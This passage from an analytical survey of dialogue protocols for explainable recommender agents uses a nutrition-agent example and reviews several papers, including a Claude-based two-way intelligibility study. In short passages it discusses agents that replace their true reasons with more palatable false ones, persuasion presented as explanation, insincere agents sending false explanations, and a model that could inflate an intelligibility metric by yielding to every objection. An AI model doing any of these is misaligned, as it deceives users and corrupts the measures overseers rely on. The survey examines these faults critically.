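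Ada may have understood every word and sent the explanation back because she wants to know more, since the protocol has no separate message for that. A confused person usually needs something simpler, while a curious one needs something new. A developer could get around this problem by letting Ada mark words in the explanation before she sends it back, but the protocol doesn't require it.

The rules also don't limit how often Unclear and Details can alternate. Unclear contains only the latest explanation, so an agent that relied on the message alone could switch between the same two explanations forever. Ciatto and colleagues expect the agent to keep a profile of the user and draw on past exchanges, which would let it avoid this. But the rules don't stop it from repeating itself, and they omit the earlier protocol's deadline.

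More specific messages help only if the agent uses them, and the earlier agent didn't use them much. It built each explanation from a fixed opening, a randomly chosen sentence about health and a randomly chosen sentence about the user's preferences. When the user criticised an explanation, Buzcu and colleagues' algorithm repeated this procedure for the same recipe, regardless of which of the five criticisms she had picked. So someone who found a sentence about vitamin B unclear might get one about iron next.

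Ciatto and colleagues turned the protocol into PyXMas, a free Python library in which each role is a ready-made behaviour that a programmer can add to a software agent. The library keeps track of which message may come next, but the programmer has to supply the procedures that choose a recommendation, produce an explanation, and learn from the user's feedback. If the explainee is a person, a small agent on her phone or computer can translate between her screen and the messages.

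PyXMas therefore makes it easier to build an agent that takes turns properly, but a developer still has to write the code that adapts the agent to Ada. Ciatto and colleagues did not test the protocol with users in this paper and list such studies as future work.

### Letting the explainee mark each part

Luo, Studer and Dastani (2023), in *Providing personalized Explanations*, draw much more information from each response. They treat an explanation as a tree of statements that leads from facts, through conclusions drawn from them, to the claim the explainee asked about. She understands the explanation if she can justify every starting fact and every step from one statement to the next.

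After each explanation, she marks every statement with 1 or 0. A starting fact gets 1 if she can justify it. A conclusion gets 1 only if she can follow everything that leads up to it, so if a statement gets 0, every later statement that depends on it also gets 0.

Suppose that Ada asks why steak is bad for her goal, and the agent answers:

1. The steak has 14 g of saturated fat.
2. So eating it tends to raise your cholesterol.
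3. So it works against your goal.

Ada marks these 1, 0 and 0. The agent can infer that she accepts the figure but doesn't see why the second statement follows from it. It learns nothing about the step from the second statement to the third, because she never got that far.

The agent now has two other explanations to consider. It could fill the gap by adding that saturated fat makes the liver remove cholesterol from the blood more slowly. Or it could instead say that the steak works against her goal because its 14 g of saturated fat is over the 5 g limit her dietitian set.

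At the start, the agent was unsure about six things. One was whether Ada accepted the figure of 14 g. The other five were whether she could follow each of these steps:

- from the 14 g to higher cholesterol
- from higher cholesterol to her goal
- from the 14 g to the effect on the liver
- from the liver to higher cholesterol
- from exceeding the limit to her goal

Ada already knows the limit, so she can see that 14 g exceeds it. Each of the six could be true or false, so there were 2⁶ = 64 possible versions of Ada. Her reply settles the first two, which leaves 2⁴ = 16. A reply of "unclear" would have ruled out only the versions in which she can follow the whole explanation.

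To choose its next explanation, the agent first discards any that contain a part it knows the listener doesn't follow. From the rest, it picks the one with the fewest parts it is unsure she follows, breaking ties by the fewest steps. The explanation involving the liver has two uncertain parts and the one involving the limit has one, so the agent tells her about the limit. If she marks everything 1, the conversation ends.

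This method rules possibilities out completely, whereas SNAPE-PM gives each one a probability. Ruling them out makes it easy to follow what the agent has learned, but a single careless mark can cause a lasting error.

The method also favours whatever Ada already finds easy. She now accepts that steak is bad for her goal, but she still doesn't know what saturated fat does. The same happens in Luo and colleagues' example, where a chatbot tells a sick user to drink more water because being sick can lead to fluid loss. When he doesn't see why it would, the chatbot decides this is too complicated to explain and says instead that being sick makes him thirsty. That's fine if he only wants a reason to drink, but if he wants to understand dehydration, it would have been better to explain how being sick leads to fluid loss.

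In this model, hearing a statement doesn't give the explainee a reason to accept it, so an explanation can only connect claims she already has grounds to accept. If Ada didn't know how much saturated fat was in the steak, the agent would have to derive the figure from something else she accepted. In real life, she would probably believe the agent or check the label.

### Why the conversation ends

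Luo and colleagues prove that their method can always succeed under certain conditions. The proof rests on how the agent discards explanations.

Say Ada marks at least one statement 0. The first statement she marks 0 in the explanation is either a fact she can't justify or a conclusion she can't draw from statements she accepts. Either way, the agent learns about a part it has to avoid. It discards every explanation that contains that part, so each failed attempt leaves fewer to try.

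The agent also reconsiders its answers to the original question at every turn. Otherwise it could spend the whole conversation explaining parts of its first answer, then parts of those parts. Any explanation that Ada can follow stays on the list until the agent gets to it.

The argument needs three assumptions:

- **There are finitely many explanations.** Luo and colleagues ensure this by giving each agent a limited stock of evidence that supports a limited number of statements.
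- **The explainee is honest.** If she marked a step 0 although she could follow it, the agent might discard the only explanation that works for her.
- **At least one explanation works.** The explainee has to be able to follow it, and the explainer has to know it.

The formal result is only that a successful conversation exists, but the argument seems to support the stronger claim that every conversation succeeds, since each failure shortens the list.

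Assuming finitely many explanations is reasonable for an agent with a few rules, but it doesn't guarantee a short conversation. If the agent knows 40 explanations and only the last one works, Ada would have to hear 39 that fail first, and she would give up long before then.

Whether Ada will answer honestly is more doubtful. She might give a step a 1 out of politeness, or because she wrongly thinks she understands it. If she does this for every step, the conversation ends immediately and the agent counts it as a success. She also has to judge every statement in every explanation. Most people would probably skip this, since the Bielefeld studies found that people gave software explainers little substantive feedback even when they could just type a question. Luo and colleagues did not test the method on people.

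The last assumption sets aside much of what makes explaining hard. The result shows that an agent can find an explanation suited to Ada if it already has one, but the agent may not have one.

### When the explainee disagrees

Ada might understand an explanation and still think it's wrong. Suppose the agent believes her steak has 14 g of saturated fat because it looked up the wrong cut, and the steak actually has only 4 g. In the thirteen-message protocol, she can insist on having steak, but she can't dispute the figure. The agent would learn that she wants steak but would still believe that this one has 14 g.

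Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, let both sides argue. Their method builds on model reconciliation, in which the agent corrects the explainee's picture of how it decides. But the agent doesn't need to know that picture beforehand, because her questions and objections reveal it. There are four moves:

- **Query:** the explainee asks for a reason. After her opening question, she may only ask about premises of the agent's arguments, and never about the same one twice.
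- **Support:** the agent answers a query with an argument that it hasn't used before.
- **Refute:** either side gives a new argument that contradicts something the other has said.
- **Understand:** either side acknowledges what the other has said. This is possible only when the side has no other move left.

For example, Ada asks why the agent left out the steak. The agent answers that the steak has 14 g of saturated fat and that it leaves out dishes with more than 5 g. She objects that it can't have such a limit, because it recommended salmon last week and salmon is fatty. It replies that the salmon had only 4 g of saturated fat, and that the limit doesn't cover other kinds of fat. Ada has no more questions or objections, so she makes the "understand" move, which doesn't mean she agrees with the limit.

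The agent learned from her objection that she had confused saturated fat with fat in general, and it could correct exactly that. It would not have learned this if she had answered Unclear. An objection can be better evidence of what someone believes than a question, because it includes a reason.

These dialogues always end because both sides know finitely many things and can't repeat themselves, and "understand" is available when no other move is. The rule against repetition would also stop the agent in the thirteen-message protocol from alternating between two explanations.

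Vasileiou and colleagues also prove that every finished dialogue is successful, meaning that the agent's decision now follows from the explainee's picture of what the agent knows. This result is weaker than it sounds, because they assume that the explainee afterwards adds the agent's arguments to that picture and removes whatever conflicts with them. In their worked example, the agent has no counterargument to the explainee's last objection, but the dialogue still counts as a success because she then drops part of that objection.

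They defend this by arguing that the listener's picture covers only what the agent thinks, so she can adopt the agent's arguments without believing them. That's fair if the agent reports its reasons correctly, but the proof doesn't show that a real person would form the right picture.

In the same example, the similarity between the explainee's picture and the agent's knowledge is 0.90 after a dialogue and 0.50 after a single explanation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Dialogues usually scored higher in tests on randomly generated knowledge bases too, though some ran to more than 100 moves. The score measures how much the explainee's and the agent's statements and their consequences overlap, so an agent can raise it just by passing on more of what it knows. Telling Ada about the protein minimum would raise the score even if she only wanted to know about steak.

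### Weighing arguments

People may find an argument less convincing after hearing an objection to it, without rejecting it outright. Rago, Li and Toni (2023), in *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*, represent this with numbers. Each side gives every argument an initial weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts it for the arguments that attack or support it. A side accepts the claim under discussion if the claim's final score is above 0.5 and rejects it if the score is below 0.5.

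Take the claim "Steak suits my goal". The numbers below come from one of Rago and colleagues' examples, slightly simplified, and the dishes are added. Ada gives the claim an initial weight of 0.6 and has three arguments in mind:

- Steak has a lot of protein (0.6). This supports the claim.
- Steak has a lot of saturated fat (0.8). This attacks the claim.
- It's only one meal (0.6). This attacks the argument about fat.

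If the attack on an argument is stronger than the support, the argument's weight falls by a fraction equal to the difference. The argument about fat has an attacker at 0.6 and no support, so it falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32. If the support is stronger, the weight rises by the same fraction of its distance from 1. The claim has support of 0.6 and an attack of 0.32, a difference of 0.28, so it rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.712. Ada thinks steak suits her goal. The agent, which starts from other weights and arguments, arrives at 0.336 and disagrees.

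The agent now adds an argument that supports the one about fat: "You've had fatty meals all week." What happens next depends on how much weight Ada gives it.

| Weight Ada gives the new argument | Argument about fat | "Steak suits my goal" | Ada's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.648 | Still accepts the claim |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.432 | Now rejects the claim |

The agent can't see these weights, only whether Ada has changed her mind. If she hasn't, it can try another argument. Ada can also use arguments to try to change the agent's mind. A designer decides how much weight the agent gives to what people tell it, from 0 (it never learns from them) to 1 (it believes everything they say). If the agent gave Ada's arguments full weight, she could easily correct it about the wrong cut of steak, but she could also easily talk it out of good advice.

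Rago and colleagues compared several ways for the agent to choose its arguments. It could give its main arguments all at once, give the strongest one each time, or work out beforehand how each argument would affect the discussion. In simulations, the strongest argument wasn't always the most effective. This makes sense because Ada may already have answered, to her own satisfaction, an argument that the agent finds strong.

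The method assumes that both sides are truthful and agree on which arguments attack or support which. Its main weakness as a method of explanation is its goal, which is for both sides to reach the same verdict on the claim. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' behaviour can be seen as persuasion. Vasileiou and colleagues' goal is better for explanation, because Ada could be persuaded without understanding how the agent decides, or understand it completely and still want steak.

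### What people ask

The designers of these protocols decided for themselves what an explainee might want to say. *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) starts instead from recorded explanation dialogues, so its protocol is less likely to lack a message that people need. But people may talk differently to software, so recordings of people talking to each other are only a partial guide.

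Fisher, Rohlfing and colleagues (2024), in *Explain with, rather than explain to*, studied the explainee's side of such conversations. In 20 pairs of adults, one person had learned about a set of unusual tools, instruments, foods and animals, and explained them to the other. Each pair talked about the objects both when they were in the room and when they weren't. The explainees asked 29 questions on average about the objects they didn't know, but the number ranged from 9 to 73. The researchers sorted the questions into six types:

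- **Labelling:** "What is that?"
- **Factual:** "Where do they live?"
- **Function:** "What does that do?"
- **Reassurance:** "Really?"
- **Procedure:** "Can I try?"
- **Personal:** "Have you played it before?"

Labelling and factual questions were the most common. People asked an average of 2.95 questions about an object's function when they could see the object, compared with 1.05 when they could not.

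Afterwards, the explainees took a test on the objects' names. Those who had asked more labelling questions while the objects were present scored higher (a correlation of 0.60). Neither labelling questions about absent objects nor other types of question correlated significantly with the score. This is weak evidence that asking questions helps people learn, because the explainees knew they would be tested on the names, and people who try harder may both ask more and remember more. The test also covered only names, so it didn't measure whether other questions improved other kinds of understanding.

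None of the six types is a "why" question, but this may be because the explainers had learned only names, functions and facts. We therefore can't use the study to estimate how often people would use Why or WhyNot. The study suggests that people often ask what something is called or what a word means, and the thirteen-message protocol handles these questions badly. If Ada wants to ask "What is saturated fat?", the closest message is Unclear.

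Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, list follow-ups that they think an explainer should support. They did not test the list, but it is useful for spotting gaps. Here is how the thirteen messages compare:

| Follow-up | In Ada's case | Closest message |
|---|---|---|
| Change the comparison | "Why not steak?" | WhyNot |
| Ask for more detail | "Can you say more about the fat?" | Unclear, without saying about what |
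| Ask what the decision is based on | "Which dishes did you learn this from?" | Why, without saying what kind of answer she wants |
| Ask what would change the result | "How much fat would be acceptable?" | None |
| Change the vocabulary | "Can you explain it without grams?" | Unclear, without saying how |
| Change the input | "What if I cut off the fat?" | WhyNot, with the trimmed steak as the alternative |
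| Correct the system | "That's the wrong cut." | None that can dispute a figure |

Changing the input is especially valuable because the explainee can test her own theory. In one of Weld and Bansal's examples, a program correctly labels a photograph as a fish, but the user suspects that the label depends on the background. She removes the background and runs the program again. If the label stays the same, she has better evidence than the program's explanation alone would give. Ada can do something similar by sending WhyNot with a leaner steak, but the exchange then ends, so she would have to start again to test another steak.

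A language model could let Ada type any of these questions in her own words, so she probably doesn't need a fixed set of messages to ask them. But if the model has to turn her sentence into one of thirteen messages before the recommending agent sees it, anything the message has no field for is lost. "I don't get why fat matters" becomes Unclear, and the agent again has to guess what she didn't understand. If the model answers her directly, it avoids this problem, but something else has to ensure that the agent records her corrections and respects her final choice.

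## Explanations between software agents

So far, Ada's agent has only had to explain itself to Ada, but the fifth premise is about other agents. Suppose Ben also has a nutrition agent, which allows up to 8 g of saturated fat where Ada's allows 5 g. Ada's agent could ignore Ben's limit, copy it, or find out the reason for it. Agents have a reason to explain themselves to each other only if finding out leads to better recommendations than ignoring or copying.

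### Omicini's argument

Omicini considers open systems, which programs by different developers can join and leave. In his example, several programs help prepare a legal decision. Some are neural networks trained on different collections of past cases, while others apply written law using logic. Standard agent communication languages give them a shared syntax and vocabulary for exchanging messages. But if a network reports only that a claim should fail, the logical programs have nothing to reason with.

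Methods for negotiation and argumentation go further, since agents have to back up their statements with arguments. Omicini thinks that the programs still need to understand each other better than this, so that they can agree on a well-reasoned proposal before they present it to a person. He gives three reasons why simpler arrangements won't do:

- **Agents are opaque.** One agent usually can't see how another arrived at its output.
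- **Agents may be insincere.** Some communication languages assume that an agent only states what it believes, which isn't realistic in an open system.
- **Reputation works badly.** Agents come and go, and keeping track of their records gets harder as the system grows. A newcomer has no record at all.

He concludes that agents should share their reasoning as well as their results. Each agent, whatever its inner workings, would have a module that represents its reasoning in symbols and can restate it in different ways. He calls such agents "explanation-ready".

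The point about insincerity also counts against this conclusion, because an agent that sends false recommendations can send false explanations too. Suppose a pie shop's agent tells Ada's agent that a pie suits Ada, and adds that it has 4 g of saturated fat. The explanation helps because Ada's agent can check the figure against another source. If the recipe is secret, Ada's agent has to trust the shop's agent, as it would without the explanation.

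An honest agent can mislead others as well, if its explanations come from rules that only approximate its neural network.

Omicini argues mostly by analogy with people, who share what they know by explaining it. He warns that analogies can mislead researchers, but thinks analogies with people have helped research on software agents. He reports no experiment, so his paper gives reasons to try explanations between agents but doesn't show that they work.

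### Trading rules in the Expectation project

Calvaresi and colleagues turned the idea into a design, in which users' personal agents trade rules. For Ada and Ben, it would work like this:

1. Each agent trains a predictor on its own user's data.
2. It extracts rules from the predictor. Ada's agent gets a limit of 5 g and Ben's gets 8 g.
3. The agents exchange their rules, notice the conflict and try to resolve it by negotiation or argument.
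4. Each agent injects the rules it has accepted into its predictor, which changes what it recommends.

The agents use rules as a common language because they may have different kinds of predictors and store their data differently. Calvaresi and colleagues noted in 2021 that they knew of no work on automated negotiation in which an agent used the other side's explanations to learn what that side wanted, so the third step needed new methods.

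A common way to inject a rule into a neural network is to retrain it with a penalty for breaking the rule. Suppose the rule is to reject dishes with more than 5 g of saturated fat, and the network gives a dish with 7 g a score of 0.8, where 1 means "recommend" and 0 means "reject". The penalty pushes the score toward 0, but if the penalty is too weak, the network may still recommend the dish.

Injection can therefore be inexact, like extraction, and the errors can add up. If the extracted rules match the network of Ada's agent on 92% of dishes, and the network of Ben's agent follows them on 95% after injection, the two networks could disagree on up to 13% of dishes.

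By the time of EXPECTATION's 2023 report, which covers the first two of the project's three years, the partners had surveyed nearly 90 methods for extracting rules and nearly 70 for injecting them, and had built software libraries for both. They had also implemented a pipeline that extracts rules from a predictor, combines them with rules from nutrition experts and injects the result. The pipeline covers most of the loop for a single agent, with experts supplying the rules that would otherwise come from other agents.

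The exchange between agents was less advanced. The partners had designed messages for sending recommendations with the rules behind them, and a shared vocabulary for foods, recipes and users. They rated their interaction protocol at level 2 on the European Union's nine-level technology readiness scale, meaning that a concept exists but nobody has yet shown that it works. They rated extraction and injection at level 3, which requires an experimental proof of concept.

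The project's two studies of its recommender, with 53 and 54 participants, tested an agent's exchanges with people. One team was still generating artificial users and designing an evaluation to test how well rules from conflicting data fit together, so the exchange of rules between agents had been designed but had no results. The remaining trials, planned for the third year, were meant to validate the nutrition adviser with people in several countries.

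### A protocol for agents that predict and explain

The Expectation plan doesn't specify how two agents settle a conflict between their rules. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) gives a more precise account. Unlike the thirteen-message protocol, its protocol has no fixed explainer or explainee. Both agents can predict, explain and learn.

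A session concerns one case, such as a dish. Each message contains the case, the sender's prediction, its explanation and a tag. The receiver compares the prediction and the explanation with its own and replies with one of four tags:

| | Explanations agree | Explanations differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictions match** | Ratify | Revise or Refute |
| **Predictions differ** | Revise or Refute | Reject |

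If only the prediction or only the explanation differs from the receiver's own, the receiver tries to learn from the message. It then sends Revise if its new prediction and explanation both agree with what it received, and Refute otherwise. If both differ from the start, it sends Reject without trying to learn. Two more tags, Init and Term, open and close the session.

The designer decides what counts as agreement. Two explanations made of logical rules might agree if the rules are equivalent. Numbers could match if they are close enough, but then two numbers that match a third may not match each other. With a tolerance of 1 g, limits of 5 g and 7 g both match a limit of 6 g, but 5 g doesn't match 7 g.

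Baskar and colleagues use the tags to define intelligibility. A session is intelligible for an agent if that agent sends Ratify or Revise at least once and never sends Reject. If this holds for both agents, the session is two-way intelligible. A session isn't intelligible for an agent that only sends Refute, because the tag doesn't show whether the agent understood the explanation and disagreed, or couldn't follow it.

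### Ada's agent meets Ben's

Suppose the two agents discuss a sausage stew with 9 g of saturated fat. Both reject it, but one cites a limit of 5 g and the other a limit of 8 g. Explanations agree only if they cite the same limit.

| Step | Sender | Tag | Prediction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada's agent | Init | Reject the stew | The limit is 5 g |
| 2 | Ben's agent | Revise | Reject the stew | The limit is 5 g |
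| 3 | Ada's agent | Ratify | Reject the stew | The limit is 5 g |
| 4 | Ben's agent | Term | Reject the stew | The limit is 5 g |

Before step 2, Ben's agent has to decide whether to change its limit. The protocol doesn't specify how, but the agent could test both limits on dishes with known answers. Suppose a dietitian has judged 50 dishes for Ben. If a limit of 8 g matches the dietitian's verdict on 44 of them and a limit of 5 g matches it on 47, the agent adopts 5 g. The session is two-way intelligible because one agent sent Revise and the other sent Ratify.

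Suppose instead that 8 g gets 47 right and 5 g gets 44. Ben's agent keeps its limit and sends Refute. Ada's agent tries 8 g on its own records, finds that it does worse than 5 g, and also sends Refute. The agents could repeat this forever, so Baskar and colleagues add a version of the protocol that allows each kind of repetition at most k times. When the session ends, both agents keep their rules.

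By the definition, this session is intelligible for neither agent, even though each understood the other's rule well enough to test it. Both limits might be right, because Ada wants to lower her cholesterol and Ben may be trying to gain weight. But a message has no field for the evidence behind a refusal, so the agents can't find out whether their dietitians were judging dishes for different purposes.

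Ada's agent rejects a dish with 6 g of saturated fat and Ben's recommends it. Their limits differ too, so Ben's agent has to send Reject immediately. The disagreement about limits doesn't affect the stew, because both agents would leave it out anyway. It does affect the 6 g dish, but oddly, that is the case in which the protocol ends the exchange. Whichever agent receives the closing message may still learn from it but can't reply.

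The rules also don't allow a partial concession. If Ben's agent lowered its limit from 8 g to 6 g, it would have to send Refute, because 6 g still isn't 5 g. Baskar and colleagues describe sessions in which a person teaches a machine over several rounds of Refute and Revise. This contradicts their formal rules, under which Revise means that the sender now agrees completely, and they prove that the other agent won't then send Refute. A workable protocol would need a tag for "I have changed my rule, but not all the way to yours".

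### Why sessions end, and what agreement is worth

The proof that sessions end assumes that the agents are compatible, meaning they always reach the same answer about whether two predictions match and whether two explanations agree. Suppose Ada's agent sends Ratify because it has found that the two agents' predictions match and their explanations agree. Ben's agent hasn't changed since its last message, so it makes the same comparison, gets the same result, and either sends Ratify too or closes the session. For similar reasons, Revise can lead only to Ratify, and Reject only to Reject.

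Refute is the only reply that allows several continuations. A long session therefore has to repeat one tag many times, and the cap of k repetitions limits this. The proof that sessions end fails if the agents are not compatible, because their messages can then repeat in a cycle.

Baskar and colleagues also consider why agents would consult each other if they could ask an "oracle", a source assumed never to be wrong. One reason is that asking the oracle might mean running an expensive experiment. If Ada and Ben had the same goal, their agents could split 100 dishes between them, ask a dietitian about 50 each, and share what they learned.

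If one agent has the dietitian's verdict on a dish and the session ends in full agreement, the other agent must have the same verdict, because the first agent has to match the dietitian and the second agrees with the first. The explanation they agree on may still be wrong, since the dietitian gave only a verdict and no reasons.

### Evidence from people and programs

Baskar and colleagues applied the protocol's tags to earlier studies in which people worked with programs, but did not run the protocol on pairs of software agents.

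In one of these, a program checked chest X-rays for Covid-19 and explained its verdicts using a decision tree. A senior radiologist assessed its output for 30 images. Baskar and colleagues count 17 of the radiologist's responses as Ratify, 11 as Refute and 2 as Reject. The radiologist agreed with the program's verdict on 21 images, but thought the explanation was incomplete or incorrect for four of them. An agent that compared only verdicts would have missed these four disagreements. This is a good reason to exchange explanations as well as predictions, because a program that reaches the right verdict through faulty reasoning may get the next case wrong.

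PEIRS, a program from the early 1990s, interpreted pathology reports. A pathologist read the rules behind each interpretation and corrected any that were wrong, and the program updated its rules to match. It started with about 200 rules and reached 950 after about 120 working days, although the pathologist had no programming experience. It got both the interpretation and the explanation right about 92% of the time. A later commercial system that learned in the same way had about 3,000 rules by 2013. It stayed in use until October 2022 and handled about 8,000 reports a day.

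PEIRS and its successor are strong evidence that a program can improve for years by letting someone contest its rules. But the program always accepted the pathologist's corrections, which made sense because the pathologist was an expert. When two agents have equally incomplete data, neither has the authority to overrule the other.

There is also evidence that injecting knowledge works. In a series of drug-design experiments, researchers gave neural networks logical statements about molecules, based on what chemists knew. They used 73 datasets and two types of network:

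| Type of network | Better with the knowledge | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | 71 | 0 | 2 |
| Graph neural network | 63 | 9 | 1 |

Baskar and colleagues treat each improvement as a Revise message, so they would say that the chemists' knowledge was intelligible to the network. That is a loose use of "intelligible", but the results show that networks can benefit from rules they didn't learn themselves, which the last step of the Expectation design requires. But rules extracted from another agent's network would be less reliable than the chemists' knowledge, because they would also contain that network's mistakes.

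### The protocol with a language model

The 2023 paper did not include an implementation. Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, built one with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a study of agent communication protocols, the implementation's two agents communicate through a central procedure rather than directly. The procedure calls them in turn, stores each message in a shared database, and gives it to the other agent as context.

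Mestha and colleagues tried two tasks. In the first, the model diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, four for each of five conditions. The other agent combined a database of human experts' diagnoses and reports with a language model that judged whether two reports were consistent. In the second task, the model proposed ways to synthesise 20 small drug molecules, and chemists responded. One chemist was on the research team, and two others took part in separate trials. Each session was limited to ten messages.

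The table shows the number of sessions out of 20 in which each outcome occurred. The X-ray figures are medians of five runs.

| Task and human side | Two-way intelligible | Human side never disagreed | Human side never disagreed and revised at least once | Model never disagreed and revised at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, database | 19 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| Molecules, chemist on the team | 18 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
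| Molecules, chemist 1 | 19 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Molecules, chemist 2 | 17 | 7 | 0 | 11 |

With the chemist on the team, the two sides agreed within three messages in eight sessions, and after some refuting and revising in seven more. So the model could often use written criticism to reach an answer the chemist accepted. Chemist 1 knew less chemistry than chemist 2 but had more intelligible sessions, which the researchers attributed to chance variation in the model's proposals.

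This version made it easier for an exchange to qualify as two-way intelligible, so the high rates are less impressive than they look. An agent could send Reject only after a set number of messages. It also sent Revise whenever it disagreed and had changed its prediction or explanation. The original protocol requires the change to bring it into agreement with the other side. If Ben's agent moved from 8 g to 12 g after receiving Ada's 5 g, the move would count as a sign of understanding in this version.

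Almost all the learning went one way. The human side never revised its view in a session without also disagreeing at some point. In sessions where it never disagreed, it had accepted the model's first answer. The database's contents were fixed and treated as correct in the experiment, so they could not be revised.

Another problem is that the trials with the two outside chemists lacked a check used in the other experiments, where the model was supposed to revise its answer only if this improved its accuracy on a separate set of cases. Without that check, the model could revise its answer, and so count as having understood the chemist, without performing any better. A model that gave in to every objection would get an excellent score for intelligibility. A newer model might propose better syntheses, but giving in would still raise its score.

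The X-ray task comes closest to an exchange between software agents, because no person took part while it ran. But one agent was always right and could never learn, so the task was more like an exam with feedback than a meeting between Ada's agent and Ben's.

### Why not send something other than rules?

Ben's agent could learn from Ada's without any explanation, by sending it a list of dishes and training its own network on the verdicts it got back. This works even if the two agents use entirely different predictors, so it's a serious alternative to trading rules.

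Explanations can still save effort. Suppose that Ben's agent is looking for the saturated-fat limit, which could be anywhere from 0 to 20 g in steps of 0.1 g. It asks about dishes that pass every other condition, and each verdict halves the range. It needs up to eight verdicts, because there are 201 possible limits and seven verdicts can distinguish only 2⁷ = 128. A single message stating the rule would give it the same limit. If the agent doesn't already know that saturated fat is what matters, it may need many more verdicts, and the rule becomes more valuable.

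The agents could also share their data, and sometimes this settles a conflict that rules can't. Suppose that Ada and Ben do have the same goal, and that their agents have these records:

| | Highest saturated fat in an approved dish | Lowest saturated fat in a rejected dish | Limit chosen halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's agent | 4 g | 6 g | 5 g |
| Ben's agent | 5.5 g | 10.5 g | 8 g |

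Each limit fits its own agent's records. If Ada's agent tried Ben's limit of 8 g, it would wrongly approve its 6 g dish, and if Ben's agent tried Ada's limit of 5 g, it would wrongly reject its 5.5 g dish. The agents would therefore keep refuting each other's limits until the session ended. Yet their records are consistent, and together they place the limit between 5.5 g and 6 g. Both agents' rules were wrong, but exchanging only the rules would not have revealed this.

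The agents could find this out from two counterexamples, without sharing all their data. Ben's agent could reply to the 5 g limit with the approved dish that breaks it, and Ada's could reply to the 8 g limit with its 6 g dish. An exchange of rules and counterexamples would therefore be better than one of rules alone, and almost as easy to read.

An agent could also send the internal numbers of its neural network, known as weights, or the intermediate results the network computes for a particular dish. Both contain details that a short rule leaves out. If Ada's and Ben's agents ran copies of the same network, sending these might well work better than extracting rules from one and injecting them into the other.

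There are three main replies in favour of rules: they protect privacy, they work between different kinds of predictors, and people can read them.

**Privacy.** In the Expectation design, Ada's agent may give other agents only statistics, aggregated knowledge and extracted rules that don't explicitly refer to her. This is better than sending her meal diary, but her agent learns only from her, so its rules describe her. A rule that rejects pork and shellfish may reveal her religion, and a strict limit on saturated fat suggests something about her health. The Expectation report notes that food data can be sensitive for such reasons. Leaving out her name doesn't help if Ben's agent already knows whose agent it is talking to. Counterexamples reveal more, and so does the predict-and-explain protocol, because every message includes the case under discussion, which is a problem if the case is Ada's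 blood test rather than a stew.

**Different predictors.** Weights are hard to transfer between networks of different designs, and a decision tree has none. Even networks with the same design may store what they have learned in different units. If the first hidden unit responds to fat in one network and to protein in the other, averaging their weights would garble both. Intermediate results are also hard to transfer, because the receiver has to learn what they mean.

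Rules avoid this, provided both agents use their terms in the same way. Suppose Ada's agent means a limit of 5 g per 100 g of food, and Ben's means 8 g per portion. For a 160 g portion, these limits are the same. The agents would argue over a difference that doesn't exist, and because both messages are readable, a person might not notice the mistake either. The Expectation partners built their shared vocabulary to prevent such confusion. Baskar and colleagues instead require the agents to be compatible, and suggest that agents could establish common ground before a session starts.

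**Human oversight.** A dietitian can see from a message that Ben's agent has adopted a limit of 8 g and object to it, which she couldn't do if the agents exchanged lists of network weights. This is the best argument for agents to communicate in symbols, because it holds even where other methods transfer knowledge better. But the rules only approximate the networks, so she can't be sure that an agent always keeps to a limit it has adopted.

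The dietitian also couldn't read every session. If 1,000 agents each held one session with every other agent, there would be 499,500. A program could pick out the sessions in which an agent changed a limit, but she would then depend on the program to choose well. It would be safer to also check the agents' recommendations on a fixed set of dishes before and after they trade rules.

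## Adapting an explanation without making it false

To fit an explanation to Ada, an agent has to leave things out, use simpler words and sometimes simplify details. Each change takes the explanation further from the full account of how the agent decided. Most of these changes do little harm if Ada can ask for more, but an explanation that gives her the wrong reasons is false, however well it suits her.

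### Four departures from the full account

Take the pasta dish with 12 g of saturated fat and 15 g of protein. It contains nothing that Ada avoids, but it fails both conditions of R2. The agent can depart from this account in four ways:

- **Leaving true reasons out.** "The pasta has too much saturated fat." This is true, but the dish also has too little protein.
- **Stating reasons more abstractly.** "The pasta doesn't suit your goal." This is true as well, but Ada can't tell what would have to change.
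- **Approximating.** "I recommend every dish that has enough protein, little saturated fat and nothing you avoid." If a neural network makes the decisions and the rules only imitate it, this is false for some dishes.
- **Replacing the reasons with ones Ada will accept.** Ada has complained about food prices, so the agent tells her, "I left out the pasta because the cheese is expensive." The cheese may well be expensive, but R1 to R3 don't mention price.

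*Truthful AI* proposes a way to catch misleading statements, which it calls "truthfulness amplification": people ask a truthful system further questions to find out whether an earlier statement was misleading or not fully true. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines a truthful system as one that mostly avoids stating falsehoods. Here is how further questions would work for Ada:

| Departure | Question that could expose it | What this requires |
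|---|---|---|
| Leaving reasons out | "Is that the only reason?" | The agent answers truthfully |
| Abstraction | "What exactly is wrong with it?" | The agent answers truthfully |
| Approximation | "How often is that rule wrong?" | Somebody has measured it |
| Replacement | "Would you recommend it with cheaper cheese?" | The answer matches what the agent would actually do |

An agent that made up the reason about price could also make up the answer to the last question. Ada would do better to enter the recipe with cheaper cheese and see whether the agent recommends it. If the agent still rejects the dish, price can't have been the only obstacle.

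An agent can leave out reasons or state them abstractly and still tell the truth, provided that it gives the missing reasons and details on request. But this can mislead someone who doesn't ask, so the agent should at least say when a reason is one of several.

An agent needs to warn the listener that an explanation is approximate, or check the approximation before using it. *Truthful AI* calls a statement a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and the system could feasibly have known this. An agent's explanation would fit this definition if it relied on extracted rules that fail on 8% of dishes and the agent had never compared those rules with the network's output. Replacing the real reasons is the only change that always makes an explanation false about the system, even if every fact in the replacement is correct.

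### Why the search can find a lie

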